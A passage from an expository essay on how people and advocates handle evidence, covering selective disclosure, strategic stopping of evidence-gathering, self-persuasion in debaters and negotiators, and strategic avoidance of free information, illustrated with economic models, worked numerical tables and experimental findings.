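where λ is 1 if he cares only about the listener and 0 if he cares only about himself. The listener works backwards from the recommendation. If a stranger recommends a credit card and earns nothing from it, the likeliest explanation is that he thinks it is a good card. If he stands to earn $1,000, the money is enough to explain his advice, and the listener learns little about the card. The bonus should matter less if λ is high.

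In an experiment with 626 Americans, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Other participants considered advice about houses or medicines. Participants trusted the advice less as the speaker's reward grew, but this effect was weaker when they thought the speaker cared about them. The correlation between their average judgements and the model's predictions was between 0.94 and 0.99. The researchers had adjusted three of the model's settings to fit the same data, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds.

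In a second experiment, with 555 people, a larger incentive made listeners trust the advice more when they shared the payoff with the speaker. This result is more informative than the first, because someone who simply distrusted anyone with money at stake would have trusted the advice less.

### How much distrust is correct?

These results suggest that some distrust of opposing arguments is justified by who selected them. We can work out how much for the earlier reader, who is 80 per cent sure that rent control does more harm than good. A campaign shows her a single study. She thinks that each study has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and that campaigns show every study that helps them and hide the rest. Rappoport notes that senders behave this way in standard models where each piece of evidence is either good or bad. The table shows how sure she should be of her view afterwards.

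| Studies the campaign has | After one study from a campaign for rent control | After one study from a campaign against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

A campaign for rent control shows one study to a reader who believes the policy is harmful. If she knows the campaign has two studies, she can infer that the hidden one is unfavourable and cancels out the one she saw, so she is right to ignore the message. If she knows it has three, she can infer that both hidden studies are unfavourable, and she should become surer that rent control is harmful. Either response would look closed-minded to someone who saw only the study she read.

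But the table is symmetrical, so she should discount a single study from her own side just as heavily. If her own side's campaign has three studies, its message should make her less sure of her view.

She may still reasonably suspect the other side more. Suppose she thinks each campaign is equally likely to have one study or two. After seeing one study, she should give a probability of about 0.53 that the opposing campaign is hiding another, but only 0.40 that the friendly one is, because she expects more of the evidence to go against her opponents. Yet the two messages should move her odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. As with the unknown institute, she can honestly rate the opposing source lower without giving its evidence less weight.

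Selective reporting explains little of the results of the experiments on scrutiny. In the death penalty experiment, the researchers gave every student one study on each side, so neither side had picked the evidence. Edwards and Smith presented arguments with no source. Selective reporting may explain more of how people respond to campaigns, newspapers and politicians, because they all choose what to show.

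To distrust only one side and still reason correctly, a person must believe that the two sides differ in honesty, in how much evidence they hold or in how much they care about her. A reader who asks what the rent control campaign has left out, for example, needs a reason not to ask the same of the landlords' association that agrees with her. Her belief that the sides differ may be well founded. People also tend to trust those close to them, who often share their opinions, and this could lead them to discount opposing advice more heavily. But receivers in disclosure games are usually too trusting even when they have nothing at stake, which suggests that many people should be more suspicious of their own side.

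## Advocates who gather evidence to convince others

The campaigns in the last section already had their studies and only had to choose which to show. Advocates often have to find evidence first, and they can influence people by choosing how to search and when to stop, even if they hide nothing.

In *A Theory of Influence*, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) study a person who controls a public flow of information, such as the chair of a hiring committee who can ask for another reference or call a vote. The whole committee sees each reference as it arrives, so the chair never knows more than anyone else. A president who can choose the date of an election and a newspaper that can recall its reporters from a foreign country have similar power.

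### Choosing when to stop

Suppose the committee thinks a candidate has a 0.3 probability of being suitable, and will hire her if that rises to at least 0.5. The chair wants to hire her either way. Each reference is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first one is favourable, the committee's belief rises to exactly 0.5 and the chair calls a vote. If it is unfavourable, the belief falls to 0.16 and he asks for another, since the committee would otherwise reject her. He calls the vote as soon as favourable references outnumber unfavourable ones.

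The table compares this with a committee that always collects a fixed number of references before voting.

| Most references allowed | Chance of hiring if the committee always collects them all | Chance of hiring if the chair can stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 51% |
| 5 | 37% | 55% |
| No limit | 30% | 60% |

When the number of references is fixed, increasing it brings the committee closer to hiring only the suitable 30 per cent of candidates. But if the chair can stop early, each extra reference gives him another chance to stop while the references favour the candidate.

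The last figure comes from a general formula. Suppose an advocate stops when the belief reaches either a low point *a* or a high point *b*, and let *q* be the chance that it reaches *b* first. By the martingale property, the average of the two possible final beliefs must equal the prior *p*:

*qb* + (1 − *q*)*a* = *p*, so *q* = (*p* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*).

Here *p* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5. The chair never gives up, so *a* is effectively 0, and *q* is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor got the same 60 per cent from a single test. The formula assumes that the belief lands exactly on a stopping point, which is a good approximation when each clue is weak. The accuracy of the clues doesn't appear in the formula, because better references only make the process faster.

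The committee's final beliefs still average 0.3, so the chair hasn't made it think better of candidates on average. But its vote depends only on whether its belief reaches 0.5. A belief of 0.49 is as useless to the chair as a belief of 0, so he loses nothing if more evidence lowers a belief that is already too low, and he stops gathering evidence once the belief is high enough. Brocas and Carrillo point out that he would gain nothing from choosing when to stop if the chance of a vote in his favour rose in proportion to the committee's belief.

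Even if the committee knows what the chair is doing, it learns nothing about the candidate from his decision to stop gathering references. A restaurant owner who doesn't display her score arouses suspicion because she has seen it, but the chair does not know what the next reference would say. The committee would do better to fix the number of references in advance. With three every time, it would make the right decision in 78 per cent of cases. When the chair can keep gathering them indefinitely, it is right in 70 per cent, the same as if it read no references and rejected everyone.

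An advocate may also stop after bad news if he has a second-best outcome to protect. Suppose the committee offers a permanent job if its belief is at least 0.8 and a one-year contract if it is between 0.4 and 0.8. The chair values the permanent job at 1, the contract at 0.7 and a rejection at 0. If the belief falls to 0.4, gathering more evidence would give him an even chance of raising it to 0.8 and would otherwise end in rejection. That is worth only 0.5 to him, so he stops and accepts the contract. If he valued the contract at 0.3, he would continue.

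His influence shrinks if committee members can make their own enquiries. Brocas and Carrillo find that he must then keep supplying evidence until nobody wants to look further, much like Matysková and Montes's sender. According to a news release from their university, USC, competition between sources of information also weakens the effect and can eliminate it.

### Searching in private

A drug company, unlike the chair, can run a trial and keep the result to itself. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a study of 4,209 trials that companies and other sponsors had to report to the US authorities in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41 per cent were reported by the one-year deadline.

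Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that this freedom often leaves an advocate no worse off, though it seems that it should ruin her credibility, because anyone who can keep testing will eventually get a result worth showing. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys it only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. A seller who had to publish the result of a single test would choose one that all good products and a third of bad ones pass, and would make a sale two-thirds of the time.

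Now suppose the seller tests in private and shows only the results she likes. The customer doesn't know how many tests the seller was able to run, only that there is a one-half chance it was one, a one-quarter chance it was two, and so on. With the same test, half of all bad products would pass at least once. A pass would leave the customer only 67 per cent sure that the product is good, and she wouldn't buy.

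The seller therefore uses a harder test, which a bad product passes only a fifth of the time. She repeats it as often as she can and shows the customer a pass if she gets one, so a third of bad products still end up with a pass to show. If the customer took the pass at face value, she would be 83 per cent sure that the product was good. She allows for failures she may not have been shown, so she is 75 per cent sure, and she buys. The seller again makes a sale two-thirds of the time.

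Arieli and Stewart's main result requires that the seller can always run at least one test, and that the customer can respond to unexpected evidence in a way the seller likes no better than the responses she was aiming for. Such a response always exists when the seller cares only about what the customer does. The testing requirement matters in this example because the seller's plan depends on selling every good product, and a seller who couldn't run a test would have no evidence to show for hers.

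Dai and colleagues look for cases in which private testing does hurt the advocate. Their advocate starts with a public test and may then be able to run more tests in secret. One of their examples can be applied to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. She doesn't prescribe it if she thinks it has less than a one-third chance of working, prescribes it to some patients if the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and prescribes it to everyone if the chance is higher. These outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the drug company.

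Suppose the doctor's belief starts at 0.2. If the company could promise to run no further trials, its best public trial would move it to either 0 or one-third. By the formula above, her belief would reach one-third 60 per cent of the time, so the company would expect 1.2.

But suppose there is an even chance that the company can run one more trial, which would show for certain whether the drug works. Once the doctor's belief that it works reaches one-third, the company would run this trial in secret. If the drug works, it would publish the result and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If not, it would say nothing and hope to keep the 2. A doctor who sees no second trial should therefore lower her belief from one-third back to 0.2 and stop prescribing, so the company can no longer get an expected payoff of 1.2.

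Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender could gain by proving one of the possibilities it leaves open. They show that, in settings like this one, a sender can always match the payoff from full commitment only if his best test never leaves the receiver with such a belief. The prosecutor and the seller both meet this condition, because a positive result already gets them everything they want.

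The receiver must also be uncertain about what the sender could have done. If the doctor knew that the company could run exactly one more trial, the company could run a pointless one and publish it to prove that it was hiding nothing.

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem also applies here, because the company cares only about what the doctor does, but the theorem implies that the company can get its 1.2. The two results differ in what they allow the doctor to believe when she sees unexpected evidence. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may believe anything. She could refuse to prescribe the drug even after seeing conclusive proof that it works, and the company would then have no reason to run the second trial. Dai and colleagues require her to accept that proof, which is a more sensible assumption about doctors. When Arieli and Stewart adopt a similar assumption, they need an extra condition,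 which is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement of credible beliefs if the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

Both papers also let the receiver see exactly how the sender designed any test he shows. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) considers a sender who can prove only that his findings reached a certain grade. In the paper's example, the prior is 0.25, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. The only certificate shows that the chance is at least 0.5.

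If the receiver could watch the research, the sender would aim for a belief of 0.8 and expect a payoff of about 0.94. When the research is private, the sender could always gain by running a slightly weaker test that earns the certificate more often. The receiver therefore takes the certificate to mean a belief of exactly 0.5, and the sender's expected payoff falls to 0.5. If the sender could certify only certainty, he would have to find out the truth, which is best for the receiver.

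Secrecy can even help the audience. In Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, evidence costs money and the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate. If the receiver can see whether he searches, he doesn't, because the evidence wouldn't change her estimate on average. If she can't see, he has a reason to search and show her only good news. He does this when evidence is cheap enough and certifying it costs a little, and she then learns something whether or not he shows her any evidence.

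### Advocates who believe their own case

These advocates don't deceive themselves. The chair has the same beliefs as the committee, and the seller remembers the tests she hid. Some psychologists think that real advocates also search for evidence in a biased way and come to believe their own case as a result.

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes what he is saying shows none of the signs of lying, doesn't have the mental work of keeping up a lie, and may get off more lightly if others find out that it was false.

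In the same year, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning. They think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue, which means finding reasons that will convince others and judging the reasons others give. A speaker needs reasons for her own side and can leave her opponents to supply the rest, so people who reason alone should be one-sided, and discussion should correct this. In support, they cite logic puzzles that most people get wrong alone but small groups often solve together. On their account, people convince themselves as a by-product of looking for reasons to convince others. Mercier dislikes the term self-deception, and told Scientific American in *Living a Lie* that no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part. He also suspects that overconfidence backfires in the long run.

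The argumentative theory can explain both habits that Taber and Lodge observed. Someone preparing for an argument needs material from her own side and has to study opposing arguments closely enough to answer them. But the students they observed had nobody to convince. The theory has to assume that people keep these habits without an audience, which makes it hard to test by removing the audience.

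### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

A better test varies when people learn which side they are on. In Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, pairs of students read testimony from a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student acted for the motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000, and the other for the driver. They estimated what a judge had awarded, were rewarded for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. They then negotiated with real money, and delay cost both of them money.

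Some students learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. According to figures in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*, learning it first widened the gap between opponents' estimates of the judge's award by about $25,500, and the gap between what they considered a fair settlement by about $26,000. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

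Both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate when they negotiated, so the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. It largely disappeared when they read first. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large, at 0.65 standard deviations for fairness and 0.39 for the judge's award, down from 1.09 and 0.93. The effect is probably real but smaller than it first seemed. It is also unclear whether the need to persuade causes it. A student who acts for the motorcyclist has to argue for a large award, but she also stands to gain from one, and might simply have hoped that the judge agreed with her.

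### Watching until the evidence is good enough

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, let advocates decide how much evidence to look at. As Scientific American describes the experiment, 306 people online had to write a persuasive speech about a man called Mark, and could earn more by being convincing. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and others could say what they thought. Before writing, they watched short videos of him and could stop after any of them. Some people saw him behave well in the early videos and badly in the later ones, while others saw the videos in the reverse order.

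People who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They also ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The same happened in reverse for people who had to criticise him.

This is the chair's strategy, except that the advocate is also part of the audience. It doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. Someone who has seen Mark return a lost wallet, and doesn't know that worse videos are coming, should think well of him. Even if she stops there but would have kept watching after a bad start, that stopping rule can't raise her opinion of him on average. To find a mistake, one would have to average over both orders of the videos and check whether people who had to praise Mark still liked him more than people who had to criticise him.

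### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Schwardmann and colleagues made that kind of comparison at four international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion and have 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers questioned 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions, just before and just after each debate.

They asked debaters how likely certain factual claims were to be true, choosing claims that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one claim was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also asked how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win most of the other debates in that round. Debaters could win money for accurate answers to both questions.

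Just before the debates, those arguing for a motion rated claims that favoured it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win elsewhere. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear difference until after the debates.

Being chosen by lottery to argue for a motion is no evidence that the motion is right. If both groups had updated correctly on whatever they thought of while preparing, their average beliefs should have been equal. The gap is therefore a better sign of error than anything in the experiment with Mark. The main defence comes from Dorst's account of ambiguous evidence. Searching for arguments resembles searching for words, so if he is right, each side could move towards its assigned position without reasoning badly.

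Debaters searched unevenly, listing almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance seems to account for 44 per cent of the gap in confidence but only 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs. Kelly would point out that a debater who knows she has spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side should allow for that.

After an hour of debate, debaters could list more arguments for the other side, an average of 3.5 compared with 2.8 before. But the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides of the debate was still about 5 points, and their confidence hadn't converged. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, however, shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that political differences faded because many people were arguing against their own politics, while the debate kept reinforcing the side each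 person had to defend.

More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The competitions' own judges predicted the bias fairly well, so debaters may show it even though people in their community know about it. The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

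### Does believing it help?

If people convince themselves in order to convince others, sincere advocates should be more persuasive. The speeches about Mark are consistent with this but can't prove it. Someone who stopped watching after the favourable videos had less unfavourable information to leave out, and might have written a better speech for that reason alone.

The debates offer a cleaner comparison, because some debaters were randomly assigned a side they already partly believed in. These debaters scored slightly higher with the judges, but the difference was only marginally significant. They may also have known more about the subject, which would help even a speaker who had no feelings about it.

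The best evidence comes from two experiments, with 688 people in total, in Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). After an intelligence test, some participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Learning this raised their private estimate of their own performance by about 6 percentage points. The researchers also gave participants feedback that contained random errors, which made some more confident than others by chance. Those participants made a better impression, which suggests that confidence unrelated to ability makes people more persuasive, at least about themselves.

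This works even on listeners who know what the speaker has to gain. Suppose half of all speakers have a good case, and 90 per cent of them sound sure of themselves. Of the speakers with a weak case, 30 per cent sound sure if they are honest with themselves, and 60 per cent do if they have talked themselves into believing it. The table shows what a well-informed listener should believe.

| | Speakers are honest with themselves | Speakers have convinced themselves |
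|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers who sound sure | 60% | 75% |
| Belief in the case of a speaker who sounds sure | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Belief in the case of a speaker who sounds unsure | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The listener allows for self-persuasion, so her average belief is 0.5 in both columns. But a speaker's confidence is still evidence, and if she acts whenever her belief is at least 0.6, self-persuasion raises the share of speeches she acts on from 60 to 75 per cent. The speakers gain in the same way as the committee's chair. If she acts only at 0.7 or above, the speakers lose from self-persuasion, because she stops acting on confident speeches. This is one way overconfidence could backfire, as Mercier suspects. A speaker can't avoid it by being honest with himself, since the listener can't tell that he is.

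Advocates who convince themselves may also make worse decisions for themselves. Before the online debates, debaters had about a 65 per cent chance of winning the prize for accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for judges who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. Outside competitions, the losses can be larger. Schwardmann and colleagues think self-persuasion may explain why some financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earn commission for selling.

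## Refusing free information

Financial advisers who believe their own sales pitch lose money because they later act on that belief. Someone who can foresee how she will act on information may prefer not to have it, even if it is free. Good's theorem rules this out only if her aims will stay the same, and people's aims often change when they face temptation.

### A later self who gives in

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever happens now. She can consume something that may harm her later, and can learn for free how harmful it is.

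Suppose Maya is going to a party tonight where her friends will be vaping. Joining in would give her a pleasure worth 1 and, with probability *p*, cause her harm worth 4 later. At the party she will count future payoffs at half their value, so she will count the expected harm as only 2*p* and vape if *p* is below 0.5. This morning, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future. She halves both, which doesn't change which is larger, so she wants to vape tonight only if *p* is below 0.25.

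Maya thinks *p* is 0.55, so she will abstain, which is what she now wants to do. A friend offers to send her a summary of new research, which is equally likely to lower her estimate to 0.3 or raise it to 0.8.

| Maya's belief in harm | What she does tonight | Value to her this morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (no news) | Abstains | 0 |
| 0.3 | Vapes | 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 |
| 0.8 | Abstains | 0 |

The summary has an expected value of −0.1 for Maya because she will act on good news too readily, so she should turn it down. She doesn't expect it to mislead her, since her average belief would still be 0.55. Very confident people in the betting problem had no use for another clue but no reason to avoid a free one, whereas Maya would give something up to avoid the summary.

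She fears learning that vaping is fairly safe, and she refuses the information to protect a decision. Since she thinks vaping is probably harmful, an observer might wrongly conclude that she is protecting her opinion from evidence against it.

She shouldn't refuse all information. A study that settled the question would have a 45 per cent chance of showing that vaping is harmless, and she could then enjoy it without regret, so the study would be worth 0.45 to her. If her initial belief were 0.4, she would vape tonight unless something stopped her, so more information could only help.

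Refusing the summary this morning won't help her if she can read it at the party. She will want to read it then, because it has an even chance of giving her a reason to vape, which will be worth 0.4 to her at that point. Carrillo and Mariotti model a person who likewise can't commit to staying ignorant, and they show that she may stop learning anyway.

Suppose the temptation returns every evening, with no known last evening, and Maya always expects it to return five more times. Reading the summary tonight would gain her 0.2 tonight but lose her 0.1 on each later evening. She gives later losses half weight, so they total 0.25. If she trusts herself to stay ignorant in future, she won't read it tonight. But if she expects to read it tomorrow anyway, she may as well read it now. Either habit can therefore persist, and she is better off staying ignorant. Carrillo and Mariotti prove more generally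 that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for a person's successive selves than learning everything.

### Protecting the will to try

Present bias also makes people give up too easily. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, consider someone who is unsure of her own ability and has to put in effort now for a reward later. Confidence keeps her going, so she may not want to find out how good she is.

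Suppose writing a novel takes effort worth 1, and a successful novel brings a reward worth 4. When the time comes to write, the author will value the reward at half that, so she will start only if she thinks her chance of success is above 0.5. Looking ahead, she wants to write if her chance is above 0.25. An editor could tell her whether her chance is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9.

If the answer is 0.1, it keeps her out of a project that would lose her 0.6 on average, but if it is 0.4, it discourages her from one that would have gained her 0.6. The table shows what the editor's opinion is worth to four authors.

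| Chance that her ability is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 | Without the opinion | Value of the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Doesn't write | +0.52 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Writes | +0.12 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Writes | −0.12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | Writes | 0 |

The author with little confidence should seek out the editor, because she has no motivation to lose. The author in the third row should avoid the editor, because she is more likely to learn that she is middling than that she is hopeless. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person would refuse feedback for this reason, anyone more confident would too, unless she is so confident that no feedback could discourage her.

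People may even impair their own performance to avoid learning about their ability. In some experiments, participants with fragile confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. A bad score would then be weak evidence of low ability. Bénabou and Tirole say that psychologists disagree about whether confident or unconfident people are more defensive, and that somewhat more evidence points to the confident. Their model makes no general prediction either, because confident people have more to lose from bad news but are less likely to receive it.

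People sometimes avoid good news too. A student who only has to pass an exam may be tempted to stop revising if she hears that she is brilliant, so she may prefer to play down her past successes.

Most feedback arrives whether or not people ask for it, so Bénabou and Tirole also let a person in their model influence what she remembers. They quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down every fact that contradicted his results because he had found such facts "far more apt to escape from memory than favorable ones". A person who knows this about herself can't fully trust her memories. Suppose 40 per cent of an author's books get a damning review and she forgets half of those reviews. When she remembers no damning review of a book, she should be only 75 per cent sure that there wasn't one. Forgetting bad reviews therefore makes her less sure even about the books that never got one.

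### Taking in something irrelevant

Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, describe a voter who protects herself by learning something she thinks shouldn't matter, whereas Maya protects herself by learning less. The voter wants to judge a candidate only on policy, but knows that scandal may sway her on election day. She can control some of what she sees beforehand, but not what a social media algorithm will show her later.

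Suppose approving a candidate is worth 1 to a voter if his policy is good and −1 if it is bad. On election day, a good image will add 2 to the appeal of approving him and a bad image will subtract 2. The four combinations of policy and image are equally likely. The table shows the voter's expected payoff, by her present standards, depending on what she chooses to learn now.

| What she learns now | If she sees nothing more | If she then sees the worst possible news |
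|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.33 |
| The policy | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| The image | 0 | 0 |

If a voter learns only a candidate's policy, hints about the candidate's image can still change her mind. At worst, they would lead her to reject two-thirds of the good candidates and approve two-thirds of the bad ones. If she already knows the image, it will decide her vote. She votes on the wrong grounds, but nobody can exploit her further because nothing she sees later can change her vote.

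Kitano and Yanagita conclude that a preference for irrelevant news, which looks like a bias, can be a rational response to one's own future behaviour. The argument depends heavily on the voter's pessimism. She gives up an expected 0.50 to guard against a loss of 0.17, which makes sense only if she thinks the algorithm is likely to show her close to the worst possible news. With milder temptations she needs less protection. If only a good image could sway her, and only towards bad candidates, she would need to learn only about candidates whose policy and image are both bad, for instance through news of corruption.

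### Being seen not to look

Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman (2021) give the example of a government agency that needs one of two internet systems. It publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can read the report and invest in the right system, which would let it make a low bid. Its rival, a large company, won't invest but must decide whether to bid high or low. The table shows the small company's payoffs.

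| | Rival bids high | Rival bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and invests | 3 | 1 |
| Doesn't read it or invest | 2 | 0 |

The small company earns 1 more by reading the report, whatever its rival does. But if the rival expects it to read and invest, the rival does best by bidding low, which leaves the small company with 1. If the rival knows the small company hasn't read the report, the rival expects no investment and bids high, and the small company gets 2. The small company could show that it hasn't read the report by submitting its bid before the report comes out.

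Skipping the report in secret would be a mistake, because the rival would still bid low and the small company would get 0. This kind of ignorance helps a person only if others can see it and the person can't undo it. The option of not looking also affects what people publish. The agency wanted two low bids and gets none, so it would have to design a report worth reading. Taneva and Wiseman find that in some games this option leaves every player worse off once the designer has adjusted to it.

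### Not finding out who gets hurt

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid both $5. Seventy-four per cent chose B, according to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013).

Other participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone who cared about the stranger should have clicked, but 44 per cent did not, and 86 per cent of those chose A. Of the people who clicked and found that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 per cent chose it.

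Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so embarrassment in front of the experimenters is unlikely to explain it. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. They found that 40 per cent avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed.

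Ignorance works as an excuse even when the person has chosen it, which is odd. Spiekermann mentions one explanation, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Someone who holds this view can be sincere about fairness and still deliberately avoid finding out when a sacrifice is due.

The selfish choices that follow are weaker evidence than they look. If a participant hasn't clicked, A and B both give the stranger $3 on average, but A pays the participant a dollar more. Even a generous person should then choose A, whether she didn't click because she wanted an excuse or because she wasn't paying attention.

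Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler tried to separate these motives in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (2026). Over several days, 878 people recruited online made decisions that affected charities, and could ignore some of the payoffs. When their own money was at stake, 22.5 per cent ignored them, compared with 20.4 per cent when they were dividing money between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves, and 13.5 per cent when one option was plainly better, so there was nothing to weigh up.

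About a third of the people who ignored the payoffs when their own money was at stake also ignored them in the other two situations, which suggests inattention. Another 19 per cent looked at the payoffs only when there was no trade-off, so they may have disliked hard choices. Only 21 per cent behaved as the excuse theory predicts: they looked away only when they stood to gain, and were generous when they had to know the payoffs. These shares are rough, because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from a few choices per person, but they suggest that excuses explain only part of the 40 per cent in Vu and colleagues' analysis.

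People can make the same excuse to their future selves. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of participants ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. It attributes this to present bias combined with a wish to avoid guilt. Maya also has present bias and refuses health information, but she does it in order to abstain, so one has to see what people do next to know which kind of ignorance they have chosen.

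### When the knowledge itself hurts

All of these people refuse information because of what someone would do with it. A simpler explanation for refusing information is that some beliefs are pleasant to hold and others are painful. Economists call this belief-based utility, meaning that beliefs affect people's well-being directly as well as through the decisions they inform.

Huntington's disease is a hard case for the view that people want information because they can use it. The disease usually starts in middle age and is fatal about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and can find out for certain with a blood test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who hadn't taken the test when they joined. Over ten years, about 7 per cent took it, although the laboratory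 cost was only $200 to $300.

The untested people were far too optimistic. Among those whom doctors were at least 99 per cent sure had the disease, based on their symptoms, the average person put the chance at 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance. Untested people also lived as if they were healthy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, but people who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they did not have it. Oster and colleagues corrected the article in 2016, so the exact figures call for some caution.

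They explain this behaviour with a model in which untested people can believe what they like but must act on what they believe. Hope is pleasant while it lasts, and the test ends it for those who carry the gene. For someone who would otherwise assume she is healthy, the test is worth

*p*(Ω − δ) − *C*,

where *p* is her true risk, Ω is what she loses by living as if healthy when she is not, δ is the weight she gives to pleasant anticipation and *C* is the cost of testing. If she doesn't carry the gene, the test changes nothing, because she already believed she was healthy. If she does, it saves her Ω and costs her δ. When δ is larger than Ω, she should refuse the test at any risk, even if it is free.

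Suppose Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.4, and a healthy person who lives as if ill would lose just as much. The table compares what a free test is worth to her with what it is worth to someone who cares only about making the right plans.

| True risk | Value to someone who enjoys hope | Value to someone who only plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The planner has most to learn from the test at a risk of 0.5, where most people at risk begin, whereas the hopeful person gains most from it at 0.8, because pretending does her more harm as the risk rises. If the time and trouble of testing lowered her utility by 0.06, she would take the test at 0.8 but not at 0.5. Oster and colleagues likewise found that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms grew worse.

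The distorted beliefs are stronger evidence against the standard view than the low testing rates. People put off many things that would benefit them, such as sorting out their pensions, so low testing rates alone would not be enough to reject that view. But neither delay nor the cost of a test would make people think they are healthier than they are. There is also little sign that people would misuse the result, as Maya would, since those who knew they carried the gene mostly changed their plans in sensible ways.

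But people also have strategic reasons to avoid this test. *Huntington's disease*, a clinical primer for British doctors, notes that insurers may ask for the result if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* quotes someone who was waiting to be tested partly because a bad result might crush their father and siblings. Others say that knowing would change nothing. According to the primer, under 20 per cent of people at risk ask for the test, mainly because no treatment alters the disease.

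That reason may soon weaken. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, American regulators plan to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve what could be the first treatment to slow the disease. If they approve it, more people will probably take the test, but this won't show why they avoided it before, because a treatment would make the result both more useful and less frightening.

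Investors seem to avoid bad news too. In 2009 Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi reported that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling, a pattern they called the ostrich effect. An investor who has heard that the market is down already knows roughly what her account will show, so she may be sparing herself the pain of seeing the figure. She may also be afraid of panicking and selling at the bottom, in which case her reason is the same as Maya's for avoiding the summary.

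### Telling the reasons apart

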